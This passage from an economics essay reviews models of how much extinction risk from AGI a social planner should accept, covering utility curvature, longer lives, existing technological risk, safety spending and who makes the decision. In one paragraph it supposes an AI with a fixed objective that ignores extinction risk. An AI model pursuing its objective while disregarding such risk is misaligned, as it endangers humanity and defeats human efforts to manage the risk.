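| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 11 | 430 | 47,000 |
| Acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
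| Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption | 59% | 16% | 8% |

At η = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner values one year of life at about $17 million, more than Jones's source figure for a whole remaining lifetime. Correcting this raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 16%. The planner is still much more cautious than under log utility because utility has a ceiling, but the corrected figure doesn't support Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AGI would have to be almost completely safe. They quote Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If all of that risk came at the moment of takeover, it would be far above the acceptable level on their figures for η = 1.5, but below the corrected level.

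A value of six may be too low here, since it reflects what people pay to reduce risks to themselves, not what they would pay to save humanity. But a planner needs a good reason to value survival more highly, and a break-even consumption of 85 cents a year does not provide one.

### Longer lives

Growiec and Prettner's planner gains from AI only through consumption. Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases. In his second model, the whole risk of extinction comes at once. Without AI, the economy grows at 2% a year and the mortality rate is 1% a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

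| η | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious planner, halving mortality matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit as the years extinction would take away. Jones gives a simple case with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year and all live equally long. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who maximises total welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

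The objective function matters here too. A planner who maximised the average utility of the people alive at each moment would see no gain in that example, because longer lives would increase the population without raising that average. People who wanted to live longer would presumably still consider it a gain.

Growiec and Prettner accept that longer lives would favour the gamble, but they treat longer lives as a reduction in the background risk of human extinction, from causes such as asteroids and nuclear war. They argue that this risk is several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from AI, so using AI to reduce it would bring little benefit. This doesn't answer Jones, who models a halving of the rate at which individuals die. That rate is about 1% a year, far above the background risk of extinction. A better reply would be that nobody knows whether AGI would halve mortality, or whether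 medical AI could do the same without taking over the economy.

### Whether standing still is safe

In Growiec and Prettner's comparison, an economy without a takeover carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this is the wrong baseline, because if existing technology already carries some yearly risk, an economy that stops developing keeps that risk for ever. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls to 37% after a thousand years and eventually approaches zero. Faster progress can therefore be safer if it leads sooner to a technology level with less risk.

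They also explain why a richer society might become safer. In their model, better technology raises both the amount people could consume, A, and the yearly risk, but people can reduce the risk by consuming only a share of their potential, x:

yearly risk ∝ A^α x^β

The simulation sets α at 1 and β at 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, x, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption constant, x halves and so does the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they choose more safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, potential consumption grows by 2% a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8% a year in the long run.

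Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if η is above 1. Utility then has a ceiling, which makes an AI gamble unattractive and also makes people willing to spend enough on safety early enough. In the simulation, with η at 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises the reasoning behind an earlier version of the model, which is that each year becomes more dangerous but there are fewer dangerous years.

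The philosopher David Thorstad objected to that earlier version, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, because it tied the risk to consumption. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his argument, new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 model answers part of the objection by letting risk rise with technology. It still assumes that giving up consumption reliably improves safety, which is more plausible for pandemic monitoring than for a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align.

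The result also changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running experiments sooner only brings the same risks forward, while stopping avoids the risks of those not yet run. If running many experiments at once is especially dangerous, faster growth adds to this kind of risk. The paper concludes, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate may then be finite but remains above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, adds in its abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

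This does not show that an AI takeover would be safe, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who monitors the risk and responds to it. An AI with a fixed objective that ignored the risk would never reach the part of the curve where risk falls, which is Growiec and Prettner's case of mounting side effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also concerns faster progress across all technology. In their example where dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures improve at their old pace, the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. An intelligence explosion that began in AI software could easily resemble that example.

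Their objection does affect Growiec and Prettner's result, though. If the economy without a takeover faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and a well-aligned AI would remove it completely, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to 3.5%, with the rest of the calculation unchanged. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might just as well increase the other risks, for instance by designing pathogens. But people could also use AGI to do that without a takeover.

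### Paying to reduce the risk

If nobody can stop the development of AGI, the remaining decision is how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years despite this cut. The sacrifice is therefore similar to postponing the boom by seven years, except that people would at first live on an eighth of what they consume today.

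Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite an estimate that in 2020 about $50 million went to projects aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A large willingness to pay doesn't prove this conclusion by itself, because the calculation assumes the payment removes the risk completely. But safety research wouldn't have to be very effective to be worth its cost. With the same log utility, giving up 1% of consumption for ever is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of immediate extinction by about 0.05 percentage points, and an even smaller reduction is enough if η is 1.5. The case for spending more is therefore stronger than the case for any particular limit on acceptable risk.

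Jones also mentions the option of delaying the use of AI until research has made it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends his model, reported after a correction in August 2025 that pausing is the best choice in some cases. The comparisons between takeover and no takeover exclude this option because they assume that people decide once and for all.

### Whose attitude to risk

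People who agree on the size of the risk might still disagree about whether to take it. In Jones's model, if η is 2, the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year. Someone with half the average consumption should accept up to 4%, because extra income is worth more to them, while someone with twice the average should accept only about 0.8%. A model with a single planner and a single η leaves out this conflict.

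In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision for everyone. They suspect that these people fear the risk less than most people do, and that competition pushes them to take it anyway. With η at 0.7, impatience at 3% and growth of at least 10% after the takeover, their planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because the utility of the boom grows at least as fast as impatience discounts it and its total value is therefore infinite.

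The evidence on η comes from how individuals spread their consumption over time and how much they avoid financial risk. These models also use η to describe humanity's attitude to its own extinction, and Growiec and Prettner admit that they don't know whether it can. If ten villages each face an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance that nobody survives is one in ten billion. It rises to one in ten if the villages instead face a single 10% chance of being destroyed together, although each villager's risk is the same. Jones notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. A planner who also cared whether anyone was left would accept less risk than these models suggest, but data on household saving can't be used to work out how much less.
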